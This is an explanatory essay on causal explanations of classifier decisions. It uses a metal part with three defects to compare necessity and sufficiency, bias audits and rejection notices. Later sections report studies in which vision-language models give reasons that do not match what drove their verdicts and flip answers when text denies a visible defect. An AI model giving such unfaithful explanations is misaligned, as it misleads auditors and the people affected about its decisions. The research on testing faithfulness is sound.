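*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) calls a cause strong if changing it alone would change the outcome, and describes other causes as weaker because they need the company of other components. At least in ordinary language, needing company describes two faint marks that are sufficient only together. It is a poor description of the three defects that are each sufficient alone. The scratch gets the part rejected without the other defects, but repairing it changes the decision only if they are repaired too. Oddly, the faint marks are the strong causes under this definition, since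 removing either one gets the part accepted.

The two sides can agree on every verdict the classifier would give. A factory therefore doesn't need to settle their dispute, as long as it tells the supplier in its notice which defects are sufficient for the result and which repairs would change it.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Classifiers and edits are not always predictable, and an engineer may want to describe many parts at once. Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation do this. For a scratch, they answer two questions:

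- **Probability of necessity:** given that a part has a scratch and the classifier rejected it, how likely is it that the part would have passed without the scratch?
- **Probability of sufficiency:** given that a part has no scratch and the classifier accepted it, how likely is it that a scratch would have led to a rejection?

Suppose 100 rejected parts each have a scratch that is enough to cause rejection on its own, and ten of them also have a dent that is enough. The other 90 would have passed without the scratch, so the scratch's average probability of necessity is 0.9. The ten dented parts would still have been rejected, so for each of them the probability is zero. The supplier of a part with three defects therefore can't conclude from a high average that the part would have passed without the flagged defect.

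Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues apply the probability of sufficiency to image classifiers in *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (2026; first preprint December 2025). Their framework consists of the classifier, a generator that turns a list of concepts such as "glasses" and "grey hair" into a picture, and a causal model of how the concepts influence one another. An explanation gives the probability that the classifier's decision would have been different if a concept had been different.

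In one example, a classifier had labelled a man and a woman as young. Adding glasses did not change either label. Adding grey hair changed the man's label to "old", but not the woman's.

These figures indicate whether a change is sufficient for a new verdict. Bjøru and colleagues note that, for a concept with only two values, they also indicate whether the original value was necessary for the original verdict. Removing the scratch from the part with three defects has a probability of sufficiency of zero for the verdict "accept". If the supplier saw only "scratch: probability of sufficiency 0", they might wrongly conclude that the scratch was not enough for a rejection.

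The causal model matters because changing one concept can change others. For another woman, the researchers calculated the probability that the classifier would have called her old if she had been old. It was 0.121 when the causal model allowed age to lead to grey hair or glasses, and zero when it treated the concepts as independent. The classifier still called her young when the generator aged her face but added neither. The researchers used a language model to decide the direction of influence between concepts, so the accuracy of the 0.121 figure depends on those decisions.

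The same question arises with metal parts, where a scratch can break a coating and let rust form, and the classifier may detect the rust as a stain. Suppose the scratch and the rust are each enough for the classifier to reject the part, and the part has no other damage. Infilling the scratch leaves the rust in the photograph, so the classifier still rejects the part. But if the part had never been scratched, it would not have rusted, and it would have passed. Chockler and Halpern observe that current methods for explaining image classifiers ignore such causal connections between pixels.

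### Repairs and audits

A supplier who learns about one sufficient defect at a time needs three repairs and four inspections to get the part accepted. Wasted repairs may be a worse problem than the delay. If the dent turns out to be too deep to repair, the supplier has paid to polish a part that had to be scrapped anyway. A complete list of defects at the start would have prevented that expense.

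Bjøru and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision from recourse, which means helping someone change it. Recourse considers only changes that a person can make. The engineer can erase a deep dent from a photograph, but the edit is useless as advice if nobody can remove the dent from the metal.

Auditors can make a more serious mistake if the classifier has learned to reject parts that carry a particular supplier's sticker, perhaps because that supplier sent many faulty parts while the factory was collecting training photographs. A clean part scores −5, the scratch adds 9 points, and the sticker adds 6, so a part with both scores 10. The heatmap marks the scratch. An auditor who sees a real defect highlighted may conclude that the system is working properly, but the sticker alone would have been enough for a rejection.

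Removing the sticker from the photograph doesn't expose the problem either. The score falls to 4, and the classifier still rejects the part because of the scratch. The auditor has shown that the sticker didn't change this verdict, but not that the classifier ignores stickers. The auditor should test that by putting the sticker on a clean part, which then scores 1 and fails.

Even that test can miss a weaker bias. If the sticker adds only 4 points, a clean part with a sticker scores −1 and passes. But a part with a harmless mark that adds 3 points scores −2 and passes, and adding the sticker raises its score to 2, so it fails. Auditors should include parts that score close to the threshold and record raw scores as well as verdicts.

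The choice of parts also affects how common the problem appears. If 990 of 1,000 rejected parts with stickers have a defect that is enough on its own for rejection, removing the stickers can change at most ten verdicts, or 1%. Yet those ten may be sound parts that the factory has thrown away.

### Reasons given to people

The same difficulty arises when a system refuses someone a loan. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2017 that people should receive counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have led to a different decision. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and thought several different counterfactuals might be more useful than one.

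The smallest change that would get the metal part accepted is to repair all three defects. That is good advice for the supplier, but it doesn't show that each defect was enough to reject the part. Offering several counterfactuals wouldn't help, since this part has only one minimal counterfactual.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, by contrast, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and its implementing regulation requires the principal reasons. Telling applicants only that their credit score was too low for the lender's scoring system is not enough. Because the requirement for specific reasons is in the Act itself, a regulator cannot remove it by withdrawing guidance.

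A counterfactual can leave out some of the reasons for a decision, whereas a list of principal reasons can leave out which changes would reverse it. "Scratch, dent, stain" might mean that a part needs all three repairs or just any one of them. Credit applicants face the same ambiguity if a notice lists low income and a short credit history as reasons without indicating whether improving one would have been enough.

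Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan compared the two approaches in 2020. Both highlight only a few features, and they argued that both depend on often unstated assumptions, such as that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. They also pointed out that choosing which features to disclose gives the decision-maker power over the applicant. A lender with several sufficient reasons could truthfully disclose only the least embarrassing one.

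A stated reason can also be irrelevant to the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) discusses a loan applicant who would still have been refused with a higher credit score, no matter which other facts are held at their actual values. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, her score by itself is therefore not a cause of the refusal.

### Reasons written by vision-language models

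A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and can answer in sentences. An inspector can ask such a model whether a part is defective and why. If it answers "yes, because of the scratch", the inspector could remove the scratch and ask again. No published study seems to have run this test on manufacturing defects, although several come close.

It is easiest to check whether the named defect exists. *AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) extracts the type and location of the defect from a model's explanation and compares them with human annotations. Its "faithfulness" score measures agreement with those annotations, not whether the defect influenced the verdict. For images with several combined defects, the method doesn't check the named type for faithfulness, and naming a single type adds nothing to the completeness score. With the paper's settings, a model that correctly rejected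 our part but named and located only the scratch would score 1 for faithfulness and 0.75 for completeness.

Models sometimes fail even this check. *LDU-Bench* (2026), which tests models on defects in the circuit patterns of computer chips, found that commercial models could usually detect a defect but could not reliably identify its type, location or likely cause.

*Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) tested whether verdicts depend on the defect, using Clef-flash, a model that gives the probability of a defect without writing a reason. Lee replaced one block of a photograph at a time with the matching block from a picture of a normal product and measured the change in the model's score. Overall, the decision depended on the region with the defect, but the effect was clear for 6 of 15 products and reversed for 2.

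The model's attention map, which many people would read as its explanation, ranked the defect low, scoring 0.391 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Hiding the whole image from the part of the network that produces the map did not change any verdicts at the default threshold, because the information reached the decision by another path. An attention map can therefore rank a defect low even when the verdict depends on it.

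Text can also influence a model's decision. In an example from *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), three models correctly identified a chipped bottle as defective. When the researchers added a description that denied the chip, two of the three changed their answers, and one model's probability for "defective" fell from 98.8% to 10.7%. This is only one example, but it suggests that auditors should test the effect of an operator's notes as well as that of the picture.

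The closest test of written reasons, *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), uses everyday and driving scenes. It asks a model a question about a picture, asks it to explain its answer, and then edits the visual evidence that the model cited. The model passes if its new answer and explanation both fit the edited picture. In one failure, a model identified a racket by its strings, then gave the same answer and reason after the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface. The best of six models scored 0.60 out of 1, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

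The scoring allows for overdetermination, where a decision has more reasons than it needs. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still call it a car after the headlights are removed and pass, as long as its explanation no longer mentions them. A model that gave the scratch as its reason, then the dent once the scratch was removed, would also pass, but this would not show that the scratch had affected the first decision. The test also makes at most two cumulative edits per picture, so it would end before our part was accepted.

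*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses about 5,300 test cases built from roughly 3,400 pictures. In each case, the researchers removed one object and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. They then checked whether the models mentioned the object more often when removing it had a larger effect. Across eight models, the average correlation was 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other when the models explained an answer they had already given. When the models reasoned before answering, the averages were 0.20 and 0.13.

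Masking may account for some of these low figures, because a model could have used an object it mentions even if removing that object barely shifts the probabilities. The study removed only one object at a time, so it cannot distinguish this case from one where the model mentions an object it never used. For metal parts, an isolation test of the named defect could distinguish the two.

### An accurate rejection notice

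For the part with three defects, the engineer can check every combination with seven edited photographs: three with one defect left, three with two, and one with none. The notice should report those results without calling any defect the main reason. The edits don't show how much each defect contributed to the original score, and the supplier doesn't need that information.

An engineer who has tested only the scratch should claim less: "The scratch is enough for a rejection. We have not checked whether other defects are too, so repairing the scratch may not be enough." After all seven tests, the notice could read:

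> Our inspection system rejected this part, which has a scratch, a dent and a stain. Any one of these is enough for rejection. When we edited the defects out of the photograph, the system rejected every version that still showed one or two of them and accepted the version that showed none. You would need to repair all three. We expect the part to pass if the repairs leave no visible damage, but we will have to inspect it again to be sure.
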